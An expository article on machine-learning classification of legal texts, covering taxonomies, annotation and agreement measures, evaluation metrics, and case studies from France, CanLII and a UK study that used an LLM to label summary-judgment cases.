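# Machine Learning for Classifying Statutes and Case Law, and How Far It Can Be Trusted

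## What legal classifiers do and how their accuracy is expressed

Legal text classification is the use of computer programs to sort statutes, court decisions and other legal documents into categories. The program, called a classifier, assigns each text one or more labels from a list that people have drawn up, such as "tenancy", "insurance" or "overruled". Courts, government departments, legal publishers and researchers use classifiers because they hold far more legal text than their staff could read and label. Many wrong labels do no harm, but a few keep a lawyer from finding the document that decides a client's case.

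### Statutes, decisions and precedents

A statute is a written law passed by a legislature. Many statutes authorise a government department to fill in the detail through regulations. The Department of Justice Canada's *Where our legal system comes from* explains that these regulations also have the force of law. A court decision settles a single dispute, and the judge usually gives reasons in a document called a judgment or an opinion.

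In common-law systems, such as those of England, most of the United States and Canada outside Quebec, a decision also affects people who had no part in the dispute. It becomes a precedent, which later courts must or may follow, and part of the body of decisions called case law. Whether a court must follow a precedent depends on which court set it. Higher courts bind the courts below them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *What is the difference between common law and statute law?* A decision from another Canadian province is only "persuasive", according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Common Law*, so a judge may adopt it or not. In civil-law systems such as Quebec's, judges turn first to a written code and then look at earlier decisions for consistency. "Civil law" can also mean private disputes as opposed to criminal ones, and a list of categories may use it in either sense.

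Statutes and court decisions depend on each other. CALI's *Judicial Opinions & Common Law*, a chapter of an American legal textbook, points out that legislatures write in terms too broad to settle particular facts without interpretation. The courts' readings of a statute therefore become part of the law. A new statute, in turn, displaces the precedents on its subject. A lawyer who misses a decision that narrowed a statute, or relies on a decision that a statute has since replaced, gets the law wrong.

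Simon Greenleaf, the only lawyer in Gray, Maine, in 1807, based an argument on an English decision that seemed to settle the point. The court gave it no weight because later judges had overruled it. Ogden's (1993) history of legal citation indexes, *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law*, traces the first American list of overruled cases to that embarrassment.

Clients can lose a good deal of money when a lawyer misses relevant law. In 1967 Rosemary Smith hired the lawyer Jerome Lewis for her divorce in California, where spouses share equally the property they acquire during marriage. Lewis told her that her husband's retirement benefits, the couple's only significant asset, were not shared property, and he left them out of the case. The standard reference works of the day uniformly gave the opposite answer for benefits of this kind, and the California Supreme Court had agreed with them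 four years earlier. Smith sued Lewis, a jury awarded her $100,000, and the California Supreme Court upheld the award in *Smith v. Lewis* (1975). The court held that a lawyer need not always be right but must know the elementary rules and discover others that "may readily be found by standard research techniques". It also held that even where the law is unsettled, as it arguably was for the federal part of the pension, a lawyer must do reasonable research before choosing a course.

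### Organising the law by hand

Lawyers were classifying lawsuits long before they had computers. *Semantic Categorisation of Judicial Decisions in the Case Law Databases with Recommendations*, Palmirani's 2024 report for the Council of Europe, cites the *Arbor actionum*, or "tree of actions", a scheme that the scholar Giovanni Bassiano devised in Bologna in the twelfth century.

The best-known modern scheme belongs to the American publisher West. Georgetown Law Library's *Case Law Research Guide* describes how an editor reads each new decision and writes a headnote, a short description, for each important point of law. The editor then files the headnote under a topic and a numbered subdivision, the "key number". A digest arranges these headnotes by subject, so a lawyer can read everything under one number without knowing any case names. West announced the scheme in 1887, according to ABA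 Journal's *John B. West brings case law to lawyers with the Syllabi*. It has more than 450 topics and 100,000 key numbers, which lawyers on West's staff still assign, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Westlaw's Key Number System*.

European courts more often rely on a controlled vocabulary, which is a fixed list of permitted keywords, or on a thesaurus, which arranges legal concepts in a hierarchy. The databases of the Court of Justice of the European Union and the European Court of Human Rights both use keywords from a controlled vocabulary. Palmirani cautions that someone has to update the list as the law changes and keep the old terms for anyone who studies the older law.

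A digest groups decisions by subject but gives little help with the question that caught Greenleaf out, whether a decision is still good law. Lawyers built citators to answer it. A citator lists the later decisions that cite a given case, and the better ones show how the later court treated it. Greenleaf published a first list of about 600 overruled cases in 1821, and the third edition, in 1840, had 3,000. Joseph Story, a US Supreme Court justice who sent Greenleaf additions, warned that courts often do not overrule a case outright. They may leave it "shaken", reject it on a single point, or mix doubts into a long discussion from which they are hard to separate. In one entry, Greenleaf recorded only that a chief justice had called the decision "a very strange case".

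Later compilers adopted conventions to deal with this difficulty. Samuel Linn, who indexed Pennsylvania's cases in 1857, marked a case as overruled only if the later court had used that word. Shepard's, the citator that Frank Shepard began in the 1870s and that came to dominate the field, adopted a similar policy. Ogden noted an odd result in 1993: Shepard's still did not list *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 ruling that had allowed racial segregation, as overruled. Training a program on such labels also trains it on the convention behind them.

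The volume of case law was also growing. American courts' published decisions filled 18 books in 1810, about 800 in 1848 and over 8,000 by 1910. According to an 1895 study, a lawyer who wanted to keep up would have to read 200 pages a day, 300 days a year. Publishers hired more editors, but most courts could not, and when databases replaced books, these courts put online large stocks of older judgments that had never been labelled. *Legal Area Classification* (Soh, Lim and Chai, 2019), which compares methods on judgments of Singapore's Supreme Court, gives labelling this backlog as one reason for building a classifier. It also points out that courts and publishers have left behind "pockets of expert-labelled text". Most classifiers have been built from such text.

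### How a program assigns a category

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, treat classification as assigning a category to an input. In single-label classification, each document gets exactly one category, as when a court registry sends each new claim to one division. In multi-label classification, a document may get several. Classifying documents by legal subject usually requires multiple labels, since a dispute over a rented shop can raise contract, tenancy and insurance questions at once. The Singapore collection had 6,227 judgments and, after the researchers merged some categories, 8,853 labels, or about 1.4 per judgment.

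The simplest methods count words. A developer gives each category a list of telltale terms, for instance "tort", "negligence" and "harassment" for the law of civil wrongs, and the program assigns the category to any decision in which those terms appear often enough. A common refinement, tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection as a whole. In one usual form, the weight of a word in a document is

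tf × log(N / df),

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N the number of documents in the collection and df the number of documents that contain the word. Suppose that 100 decisions out of 10,000 contain "landlord". With logarithms to base 10, each use of the word counts for log(100), which is 2. The word "court" occurs in all 10,000, so each use counts for log(1), which is nothing. The same arithmetic works on pairs or longer runs of words, or n-grams, which COHUBICOL's *Data-driven*, a glossary from a research project on computational law, illustrates with sentences from court decisions. Anyone can see why a word-counting program did what it did. It is also literal, and a judgment that discusses "the lessee's covenant" without using any word on the list slips past it.

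A second family of methods uses training instead of a hand-made word list. Experts first label hundreds or thousands of documents. The developer turns each document into a row of numbers, often its tf-idf weights, and a training procedure adjusts a formula until its output matches the experts' labels as closely as possible. The developer then tests the formula on labelled documents left out of the training.

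For years the usual method for classifying legal texts was the support vector machine. In a simple version, each decision is a dot on a graph, placed according to how heavily it uses the words "landlord" and "negligence". Training looks for the straight line that separates the tenancy decisions from all the others with the widest possible margin, and a new decision gets the label of the side it falls on. Real systems use thousands of words, and so thousands of dimensions, but the geometry is the same. For a multi-label task, the developer trains one such boundary per category.

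Neural networks, which pass the numbers through layers of adjustable weights, can capture patterns that no straight boundary can. The dominant type is now the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to give more weight to the parts of a text that matter most for the task. Developers train a transformer such as Google's BERT in two stages, first on a huge amount of ordinary text, where it predicts masked words, and then, with an extra layer on top, on the labelled legal documents. The first stage reduces the expert labelling needed for the second. With only 588 labelled judgments, Soh and colleagues got better results across the range of legal areas from pretrained language models than from a support vector machine. With all 5,599 training judgments, the support vector machine did better. Part of the reason may be that BERT could take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words)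 at a time, while the median judgment ran to almost 7,000, so the researchers gave it just the opening of each one. Newer transformers accept far longer texts, and the 2019 ranking is now out of date.

The newest approach uses a large language model (LLM), a transformer already trained on vast amounts of text, so the developer does not have to train one. The developer writes a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, that contains the text of the decision and a list of categories, preferably with a definition of each. The LLM replies with one or more categories, and ordinary code checks that they are on the list. To add a category, the developer edits the prompt, whereas a trained classifier would need new labelled examples and retraining. The developer still needs expert labels to measure how often the model is wrong.

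These methods also differ in transparency. In January 2024, Palmirani scored the main techniques from 1 to 5. Controlled vocabularies and LLMs both got 4 for accuracy, but for transparency controlled vocabularies got 5 and LLMs got 2. The scores are one expert's judgement, not measurements, and LLMs have improved a great deal since. The transparency gap is easier to believe, because a lawyer can look up a keyword in a published list but has no comparable way to inspect a neural network's weights. Palmirani recommends combining techniques and always keeping legal experts in charge of validation.

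### Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy

To score a classifier, evaluators compare its labels with reference answers, usually the labels that legal experts gave to the same documents. Take 100 decisions, of which 20 really concern tenancy. The classifier flags 25 decisions as tenancy, and 15 of those flags are right. That fixes the rest of the count:

| | Really tenancy | Not tenancy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
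| Flagged as tenancy | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the standard formulas, which here come out as follows.

- Precision is the share of the flagged decisions that were right: 15 / 25 = 60%.
- Recall is the share of the real tenancy decisions that the classifier found: 15 / 20 = 75%.
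- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 67%.
- Accuracy is the share of all 100 decisions that the classifier got right, flagged or not: (15 + 70) / 100 = 85%.

Accuracy is the highest of the four figures and the least informative. A program that never flagged anything would score 80% on the same collection, because 80 of the decisions have nothing to do with tenancy. In an example used by lecturers at Wellesley College, a classifier that flags nothing reaches 99.99% accuracy but finds none of the texts it was built to find. The computer scientist Fabrizio Sebastiani describes how F1 gradually replaced accuracy as the standard measure for yes-or-no classification. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with perfect precision and 10% recall therefore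 gets an F1 of 18%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 55%.

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, but lawyers often do not. Soh and colleagues observe that missing a relevant precedent can do more damage to an argument than turning up an irrelevant one. Suppose the developer loosens the tenancy classifier so that it flags 40 decisions and gets 19 right. It now misses one tenancy decision instead of five. Precision drops to 48% and recall rises to 95%, while F1 falls from 67% to 63% and accuracy from 85% to 78%. Most lawyers would still prefer the new version, because they would rather skim 21 irrelevant decisions than miss four more relevant ones. Evaluators who share that preference can use F2, a weighted version of F1 that counts recall as twice as important as precision. F2 rises from 71% to 79% with the change.

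In the Singapore study, a word-counting program and a support vector machine labelled the same held-out judgments and had almost the same recall, finding 66.9% and 66.5% of the correct labels. But their precision, the share of assigned labels that were right, was 17.8% for the word counter and 81.7% for the support vector machine. Recall alone would not have shown this difference. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of the collection that belongs to the category, so a figure from one collection may not hold in another.

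When there are many categories, evaluators have to combine their scores, and the Stanford NLP Group distinguishes two ways to do this. Macro-averaging takes the plain mean of the categories' scores, so insurance law, with 39 labels in the Singapore data, counts as much as civil procedure, with 1,369. Micro-averaging pools every individual labelling decision, so the big categories dominate. The best Singapore model had a micro-averaged F1 of 73.3% and a macro-averaged F1 of 63.2%. The macro-averaged score is lower because the model did worse on the rare areas of law.

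### The main uses

Sorting by subject is the use of legal classifiers closest to the work editors traditionally did. Legal databases use the labels for their topic filters, so a decision missing a label does not appear when a lawyer filters by that topic. Users rarely notice, because nothing in the results shows that a decision was left out.

A statutory survey covers every provision of a code, or of many states' codes, and each provision is labeled yes or no on a single question, such as whether it sets a deadline for returning a tenant's deposit. Usually few provisions qualify, so accuracy is nearly useless as a measure for this task. Recall matters most because people commission a survey to find all the provisions that qualify.

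Classifiers that trace the treatment of precedents automate the work of a citator. The program takes the passage in which a later decision cites an earlier one and labels the earlier decision as followed, distinguished (found not to apply because its facts were different enough), criticised or overruled. The half-expressed doubts that Story complained of are as much a problem for software as they were for Greenleaf.

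Courts can also use classifiers to route incoming cases to the right division or to judges with the right expertise. A mistake mostly causes delay, because a clerk or judge can send the file on. The difficulty is the training data, because a judgment covers only the issues the judge needed to decide. Soh and colleagues give the example of a claimant who sues both in tort and over a trademark and wins on the tort claim, so the judgment may never mention trademarks. A classifier trained on finished judgments therefore has few examples of the issues that drop out before judgment, even though the papers a registry must sort on the first day still contain them all.

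## Choosing the categories and producing reference answers

Before a legal classifier is built or bought, someone has to decide which categories it will use and who judges whether a label is right. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to spot later, because a classifier can match bad reference answers almost perfectly and still be useless to a lawyer.

### Doctrinal and functional categories

A doctrinal taxonomy groups law by the concepts lawyers reason with, such as tort, contract and trusts, while a functional taxonomy groups it by the problems people and businesses bring to a lawyer, such as health, housing and work. A patient's claim for an injury caused by a surgeon's carelessness belongs under tort in the first and under health in the second.

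The choice depends on who will search. A barrister researching how courts define carelessness would have to look under health, work, traffic and several other headings of a functional list. A tenant facing eviction would get little from a doctrinal one. The Legal Issues Taxonomy (LIST) was written for people like that tenant and for the American websites that help them. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Standards, Standards, Standards to advance Justice Innovation* (2021) gives the example of the code HO-02-00-00-00, which stands for the same problem whether a website calls it "eviction", "u.d." (unlawful detainer, an American name for the lawsuit) or "kicked out".

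Functional categories are also easier to apply across countries, since landlords evict tenants everywhere but the doctrines that govern eviction differ. Partly for this reason, *Topic Classification of Case Law Using a Large Language Model* (Sargeant, Izzidien and Steffek, 2024) uses a functional list for UK summary judgments, which are court decisions made without a full trial.

### How fine the categories should be

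*Every legal help problem that exists* (Stanford Legal Design Lab, 2018) proposes three tests for a taxonomy that will supply labels for machine learning. The lab was then revising an older index that American legal aid groups had written for their own use, and that index failed all three tests.

- **Clarity.** Different people should apply a term in the same way. The index had a term "Marital Status", which made sense only to someone who could see that it sat under "Discrimination at Work".
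- **Inclusion.** Every document should have somewhere to go. The index had no place for accidents or quarrels between neighbours, because legal aid groups often did not take such cases.
- **Balance.** The top level should be short enough to take in, without lumping unrelated subjects together. The index had separate top-level headings for bankruptcy, taxation and consumer problems, which the lab thought could share one.

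Finer categories help a lawyer narrow a search, but they leave fewer examples of each category for training and testing. EuroVoc, the European Union's subject thesaurus, has more than 7,000 terms on eight levels (Walhain, Albouze and colleagues, 2025, *The EuroVoc Thesaurus*). A collection that developers have often used to train EuroVoc classifiers has about 23,000 documents with about six terms each. If the terms were spread evenly, each would have about 20 documents, but the actual distribution is far from even.

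A taxonomy with levels eases the problem, because a developer can label at the fine level and report results at a broader one where examples are scarce. Many taxonomies also give each branch a "general" category for cases that fit none of its narrower ones, and these general categories need a tight definition. In the UK study, most of the model's mistakes involved loosely defined categories for dispute resolution, a heading that could cover almost any lawsuit.

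Some issues belong in two categories. Discrimination by a landlord is both a housing problem and a civil rights problem, and LIST lets one term sit under several parents. A taxonomy like this may work well for labelling but poorly as a website menu. Illinois Legal Aid Online once used one for its menus. According to its *Legal info by topic*, staff attached too many tags, and visitors found it harder to reach the right page. In July 2022 the organisation switched its menus to a simpler list with nine top-level categories, in which each term has one place.

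### Reusing a taxonomy or building one

A ready-made taxonomy saves months of work and comes with people who maintain it. Anyone can propose a new EuroVoc concept. A working group of terminologists, librarians and cataloguers discusses the proposals, a committee from the EU institutions approves them, and translators put them into the other official languages. Few courts could afford that on their own. But EuroVoc has to cover everything the EU does, and law is only one of its 21 domains. The EU's terminology database uses EuroVoc and adds a separate law branch taken from the classification of the EU's Court of Justice.

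SALI, a standard published by the non-profit SALI Alliance, describes the work that law firms do for clients. Its codes cover the service, the area of law and the client's industry, so it suits a firm comparing its own matters better than a court sorting judgments. According to *Explore the Standard*, every code has a stable identifier and each release comes with a log of changes, so a user can tell which version a label came from. The licence lets anyone adapt the list for internal use but forbids distributing an adapted version. A court that wanted to publish its judgments under a modified list would need to start from another taxonomy, such as FOLIO, which is open and has a licence that allows adaptation.

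Sargeant and colleagues considered SALI and LIST and rejected both for UK law. One of their examples is the word "bankruptcy", which covers both people and companies in the United States and in SALI. In the UK, only individuals go bankrupt, while a failing company goes into liquidation or administration. The researchers treat "insolvency" as the company term, although the UK's Insolvency Act 1986 also covers individuals. A classifier with American categories would still file a British company's collapse under "bankruptcy", where a British lawyer would expect to find only individuals, and the label would look sensible to a developer who did not know UK law.

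The researchers then searched the websites and publications of UK ministries, courts, universities and professional bodies, and found no accepted national taxonomy. They started from the Law Society's list of solicitors' practice areas, made 44 amendments and ended with 108 areas of law. Adapting an existing list is a good option for a court or publisher in the same position, because local lawyers already know the terms and the log of amendments shows what changed. But the researchers added and dropped categories to fit the cases they had, so the list may fit other kinds of UK case less well.

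### How experts produce reference answers

Once the categories exist, someone has to apply them to a sample of documents by hand. Developers can reuse editors' old labels instead, but these follow the editors' conventions. Official labels can also be wrong, as researchers found with a US Department of Labor survey of state laws. Having experts create new labels, called annotation, costs more but lets the developer control what each label means.

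In a sound procedure, the developer first writes guidelines that define each category, with examples of what falls inside and outside it. At least two experts then label the same documents without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree, another expert, the adjudicator, decides the final label. The developer keeps the original answers, including the disputed ones, alongside the final labels.

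*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) describes each step of its annotation process in unusual detail. The researchers hired eight law students to mark features such as definitions, exceptions and obligations in EU regulations. At first every student did every task, but mistakes increased, so the researchers split the students into groups with a few tasks each. The students went through more than ten training rounds, each covering a few articles. After each round the researchers revised the guidelines, until the remaining disagreements no longer came from reading the guidelines differently.

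The students then labelled 200 provisions independently. Afterwards they learned where they had disagreed, but not what the others had answered, and could change their labels. This kept them from giving way to a more confident colleague. One of the researchers then corrected labels that misapplied the guidelines. The students also labelled 20 provisions twice, apparently without noticing, and *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* reports that a student's two labels for the same provision sometimes differed. The researchers take this as a sign that some provisions have more than one valid reading.

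Most legal datasets come with much less explanation. Braun's *I beg to differ* reviewed how 29 publications handled disagreement between annotators and found that descriptions of the annotation were missing or very thin, often a single sentence saying that a legal expert had done it. A buyer who gets an accuracy figure from a vendor can reasonably ask for the annotation guidelines, the number of annotators and how often they agreed.

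### Cohen's kappa

The share of documents on which two experts agree overstates how well they agree, because two people guessing at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each expert says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The average in Braun's review was 0.76.

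*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed to calculate one. Two annotators trained in French law read 1,015 pairs, each containing a passage from a court decision and an article of the French Civil Code. For each pair, they judged whether the court was applying the article without naming it.

| | Expert 2: yes | Expert 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
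| Expert 1: yes | 425 | 83 | 508 |
| Expert 1: no | 256 | 251 | 507 |
| Total | 681 | 334 | 1,015 |

- Observed agreement: the experts gave the same answer on 425 + 251 = 676 pairs, or 66.6%.
- Expected agreement: Expert 1 said yes to 50.0% of the pairs and Expert 2 to 67.1%. By chance they would both say yes on 0.500 × 0.671 = 33.6% of pairs and both say no on 0.500 × 0.329 = 16.4%, which makes 50.0%.
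- Kappa: (0.666 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.33.

The experts agreed on two-thirds of the pairs, and would have agreed on half by chance. The table also shows that Expert 2 said yes far more often. Expert 2 alone accepted 256 of the 339 pairs on which they disagreed.

Kappa can be low for a rare category even when people agree about most passages. In the EU study, three students agreed 95% of the time about which passages were prohibitions, but a version of kappa for three people was 0.49. Each student found only 8 to 14 prohibitions, so nearly all of their agreement was about passages that plainly were not prohibitions. Kappa also varies a lot between tasks that look alike. Two students who marked references to other laws reached 0.91, while two who marked the terms being defined reached 0.62. An average over a whole taxonomy would hide these differences, so a developer should report kappa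 for each category.

Revising labels usually improves agreement between annotators, but not always. After the students revised theirs, kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.79 for exceptions but fell from 0.78 to 0.74 for whole if-then rules.

### The French study of unnamed statutes

A lawyer can find every decision that cites article 2274 of the French Civil Code, which presumes good faith, by searching for its number. Keyword search misses a decision in which the judge writes only that a growing rent debt is not enough to prove the tenant's bad faith. Floro and colleagues set out to find such passages automatically and to test how reliably a classifier could confirm them.

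They began with 182,155 decisions from French first-instance civil courts, dated from December 2023 to July 2025, and cut the judges' reasoning into passages of one or two sentences. They trained a search model on passages that named an article, with the article numbers masked so that the model had to learn from the wording. The model then retrieved the five closest articles for each passage in a held-out part of the collection. After the researchers removed passages and articles that the decisions cited openly, 40,566 passage-article pairs remained.

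Next they gave every pair to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with instructions to answer no if in doubt. It answered yes to 4,206. One of the researchers picked 1,015 of these, covering as many different articles as possible. The two annotators labelled them all, and a third settled the 339 disputes, answering no to 314. The final count was 450 genuine applications and 565 false ones, so o3 had been wrong about more than half of the selected pairs.

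The adjudicator's reasons show why the task is hard. In 147 of the disputed pairs, the passage only stated facts or reported one side's argument. In 61, a special body of law applied instead of the Civil Code. A typical example is a consumer credit case in which the judge uses the Civil Code's phrase for incomplete written proof, which is misleading because the Consumer Code has its own rules of evidence.

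The researchers trained several classifiers on the labelled pairs and tested them only on pairs left out of the training. The best was an ensemble that combined four models' outputs, with an F1 score of 0.70, a precision of 81% and a recall of 62%. Counting words with tf-idf reached an F1 score of 0.63. Much of what the ensemble picked up was therefore vocabulary shared by the article and the passage.

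The study's title suggests that models fail on the same pairs that divide experts. That is true of false positives, where the classifier outputs yes but the right answer is no. Of the ensemble's 66 false positives, 45 were on disputed pairs, although only a third of all pairs were disputed. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because false positives can occur only where the right answer is no, and 56% of those pairs were disputed. Among the pairs where the right answer was no, the ensemble wrongly accepted 14.3% of the disputed ones and 8.4% of the undisputed ones. All nine individual classifiers also had higher false positive rates on disputed pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for seven of them.

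The ensemble also missed 172 genuine applications, 161 of which both experts had immediately labelled yes. Counting both false alarms and misses, the study's figures work out to an error rate of 27% on undisputed pairs and 17% on disputed ones. The rate was lower on disputed pairs because nearly all of them were finally labelled no, and the ensemble tended to predict no. Disagreement between experts is therefore a good predictor of a classifier's false alarms but a poor predictor of its misses.

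The ensemble's scores also did not distinguish disputed pairs from undisputed ones. Among pairs scored between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, the correct answer was yes for 98% of the undisputed pairs but only 38% of the disputed ones. A user who skipped checking high-scoring pairs would miss these errors.

Floro and colleagues got a more useful tool when they ranked the pairs instead of asking for a yes or no on each. They combined the votes of four small language models with measures of how similar the passage and article were, without using the experts' labels. Of the top 200 pairs, 151 were genuine applications, a precision of 76%, compared with about 89 in a random 200. The top 200 included only 34% of all the genuine applications in the set, so the list would help a lawyer looking for good examples of how judges apply an article, but not a scholar trying to count every application.

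### What the selection of hard cases does to the figures

Choosing cases that a strong model has already accepted is called adversarial filtering. Every negative in the French set is a pair that o3 wrongly accepted, so the set has none of the easy negatives common in an ordinary collection. A score of 0.70 on this set therefore doesn't predict the score on unfiltered decisions, which could be higher or lower. Models reject easy negatives more reliably, but unfiltered collections contain so many that even a low false-positive rate can leave the correct matches far outnumbered by false ones.

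The 76% precision depends on the same filter. Genuine applications made up 44% of the benchmark. If that share held for all 4,206 pairs that o3 accepted, about 1,900 of the original 40,566 candidates, or under 5%, would be genuine applications. Anyone repeating the result on a new collection would first have to screen the collection with a model at least as good as o3.

The filter may also have rejected genuine applications. To check, the experts labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, each for a different article, and found no genuine applications. With a sample that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Since o3 rejected more than 36,000 pairs, that rate would mean almost 1,100 missed applications, compared with perhaps 1,900 found.

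The figures also depend on which models were used. The language models that voted in the ranking were open ones with at most 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and much stronger models are available in late 2026. Better models may well raise the scores, but they will not resolve the experts' disagreement over whether a judge who repeats a phrase from the Civil Code is applying it.

### When fixed categories go out of date

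Even good categories and careful labels become outdated. In the 2024 report for the Council of Europe, Palmirani warns of several ways a fixed scheme can distort what lawyers find. These warnings are expert opinion, and Palmirani gives no measurements of how often such distortions occur.

A classification scheme can freeze a legal concept as it stood when someone drew up the scheme. Stalking is a fairly new crime, and a taxonomy written before it existed has no category for it. If no category fits, the classifier may assign none, which Palmirani calls "silence". Palmirani also worries about rankings learned from volume. A decision that breaks new ground has few similar cases and few citations, so it can rank below settled landmark rulings. If the system also promotes what users read most, the older rulings stay on top. A system that groups similar decisions together can also create a filter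 bubble, in which users may not see contrary decisions. For a lawyer preparing an argument, a contrary decision may be the most important one to find, because the other side will cite it.

Palmirani's main remedy for frozen concepts is to tie labels to dates. For instance, whether British people count as European citizens depends on whether a decision came before or after Brexit. Floro and colleagues ran into a version of this problem because a 2016 reform renumbered much of the Civil Code's contract law. The old article 1134 became article 1103, but courts still use the old numbers for older contracts. The researchers had to build a table matching about 150 pairs of old and new articles, and it was incomplete because the reform had also rewritten some articles.

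Letting users add their own tags would keep a scheme current at little cost. Palmirani gave this method the top score of 5 for avoiding frozen concepts but the bottom score of 1 for accuracy, and recommends that experts check these tags before they are accepted. The report recommends that users always be able to access the whole collection and see how the system ranks it, to guard against filter bubbles and buried decisions. It also recommends that a permanent team review the categories on a schedule, with an annotation manual so that new staff apply them as their predecessors did.

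The report also recommends that database operators record which authority and office assigned each label, the date, whether a person or a program did the work, and how the label was checked. Without this record, a label from a court's own registry can look identical to one from a general-purpose chatbot. The record also lets staff correct labels when categories change. If a court splits "harassment" into two categories, its staff can find and review every decision labelled under the old definition instead of rereading the whole collection.

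## Sorting decisions and legislation by subject

Once a court or publisher has chosen its categories, the choice of method depends mainly on how much of the collection people have already labelled. A developer can train a classifier to imitate editors if they have labelled thousands of examples, but has to use word statistics or an LLM if nothing is labelled. Canada's main free legal website has tried both word statistics and trained classifiers.

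### CanLII's two attempts

CanLII, the Canadian Legal Information Institute, publishes court decisions online using software built by Lexum. *Lexum's Approach to Automatic Classification of Case Law* (Lemyre, 2022) is Lexum's own account of its work. For years Lexum avoided subject labels because labelling by hand is expensive. Publishers who pay for it often print only a selection of decisions, and Lexum wanted to publish them all. But CanLII was adding several hundred thousand decisions a year, and almost any search returned a long list that researchers wanted to narrow by field of law.

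Lexum's first attempt, about ten years earlier, needed no labelled examples. A program picked out keywords on the same principle as tf-idf. Because legal concepts recur in many similar cases, it tended to pick facts instead. The keywords helped people skim a list of results, but they varied too much from one decision to the next to work as a filter. The program also gave high scores to insults quoted from witnesses, and Lexum put a lot of work into removing them to keep the feature from looking like "an insult generator".

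For its second attempt, Lexum trained a Longformer, a transformer designed for long documents, on thousands of decisions that the law societies of Saskatchewan and Ontario, which regulate lawyers there, had already classified. Lexum mapped the societies' hundreds of topics to 42 subjects. It compared several models, tuned the chosen one for precision and recall, and had legal researchers review the results. The labels went live for Saskatchewan in June 2021 and for Ontario in January 2022, letting users in both provinces filter their searches by subject.

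Lexum chose the 42 subjects partly by what the model could learn. It started from the headings CanLII already used for books and articles, dropped some that did not suit case law, such as "legal theory", and adjusted others where the model did poorly, such as intellectual property. It left out some subjects because there were too few examples, and immigration because the courts of the two provinces do not hear immigration cases.

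Lemyre listed six obstacles to extending the model to all of CanLII's nearly 3 million decisions. The model reproduced the different editorial habits of the two law societies, so its labels were inconsistent between provinces. It worked only in English. It could process about 4,000 words of a decision, far more than most models of the time but too few for many judgments. It did worse on kinds of case that law reports seldom print, such as small claims. In a province or court that had supplied no examples, it could assign only the subjects it had learned elsewhere, so it would have put an immigration decision under some other heading. Finally, there was too little training material, and Lexum would have to look for more outside CanLII.

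Small-claims decisions are hard to classify because editors have mostly labelled the cases they thought worth reporting. The unlabelled cases, which the classifier is meant to sort, are therefore the least like its training examples. Lemyre gave no accuracy figures for either kind of case. Such a filter can shorten a list, but its results don't prove that no other decisions on the subject exist.

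Newer models have eased the limit on text length more than they have eased the other five obstacles. LLMs also need no labelled examples, which is what attracted researchers in the UK.

### An LLM on unlabelled UK judgments

British courts do not attach subject labels to their judgments. Researchers have often sorted unlabelled collections with topic modelling, in which a program groups words that tend to occur together and a person names each group. Sargeant and colleagues reviewed this work and found the method too coarse. In one project on European human rights decisions about evictions, it produced no topic for evictions. In another, on appeals to Brazil's Supreme Court, a classifier using such topics had an F1 score of 78%, compared with 89% for one using plain word counts.

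One group of researchers gave their list of 108 areas of law to Claude 3 Opus, an LLM that Anthropic released in 2024. Their collection held 3,078 cases about summary judgment from 30 UK courts and tribunals, dated from April 1999 to June 2023. They chose the model mainly because it could read up to 200,000 tokens at once, and 1,100 of the cases ran to more than 8,000 words. They prompted it with the list and the full text of a case, and asked for a main topic, possibly a secondary one, a short explanation and a confidence score. The researchers caution that an LLM does not calculate such a score for its answer as a whole, and that its explanation may not match how it arrived at the label.

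The researchers first checked 50 cases by hand and found that Claude had labelled 35 (70%) correctly. Three of the other 15 were plainly wrong. In several more, Claude had ranked the topics in the wrong order or got one of two wrong, and in two it had slightly changed the name of a category. The researchers then removed the option of giving several topics and told the model to make sure its choice was on the list. The study's account of this change is slightly inconsistent, because both the added instruction and the final results still mention a secondary topic.

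The researchers ran the final prompt on every case and checked a random sample of 342. Claude had misclassified 44, an accuracy of 87.13%. In 26 of these the secondary topic was right but the main one was wrong, in 14 the label was wrong altogether, and in 4 the model had invented a category. The researchers also noted eight naming errors, such as "Procurement" for "Public procurement". Counting the four with the correct three-letter code as correct would raise the accuracy to about 88%.

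The expert who checked the sample started from Claude's label and corrected it if it was wrong. This is quicker than labelling the cases without seeing the model's answer, but it probably overstates the model's accuracy, since a checker may accept a borderline label that they would not have chosen themselves.

### Where the UK errors fell

In 33 of the 44 errors, the model wrongly chose a category under the loosely defined heading "dispute resolution". In a typical error, it gave "civil mediation" as the main topic of a contract case and "contract" as the secondary one.

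The weakest categories in the sample were these:

| Category | Cases that belonged there | Cases found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil mediation | 3 | 3 | 16% |
| Commercial mediation | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| Landlord and tenant (general) | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| Fraud (crime) | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| Planning | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human rights | 1 | 0 | 0% |

None of these categories has enough cases for a reliable score. The zero for planning is also hard to reconcile with the study's charts of the whole collection, where planning is one of the most common public-law topics. The model assigned most of those labels, so it was evidently using the category. The mediation figures are more informative because there were many false alarms. With three correct labels and a precision of 16%, Claude must have assigned "civil mediation" to about 19 cases in the sample.

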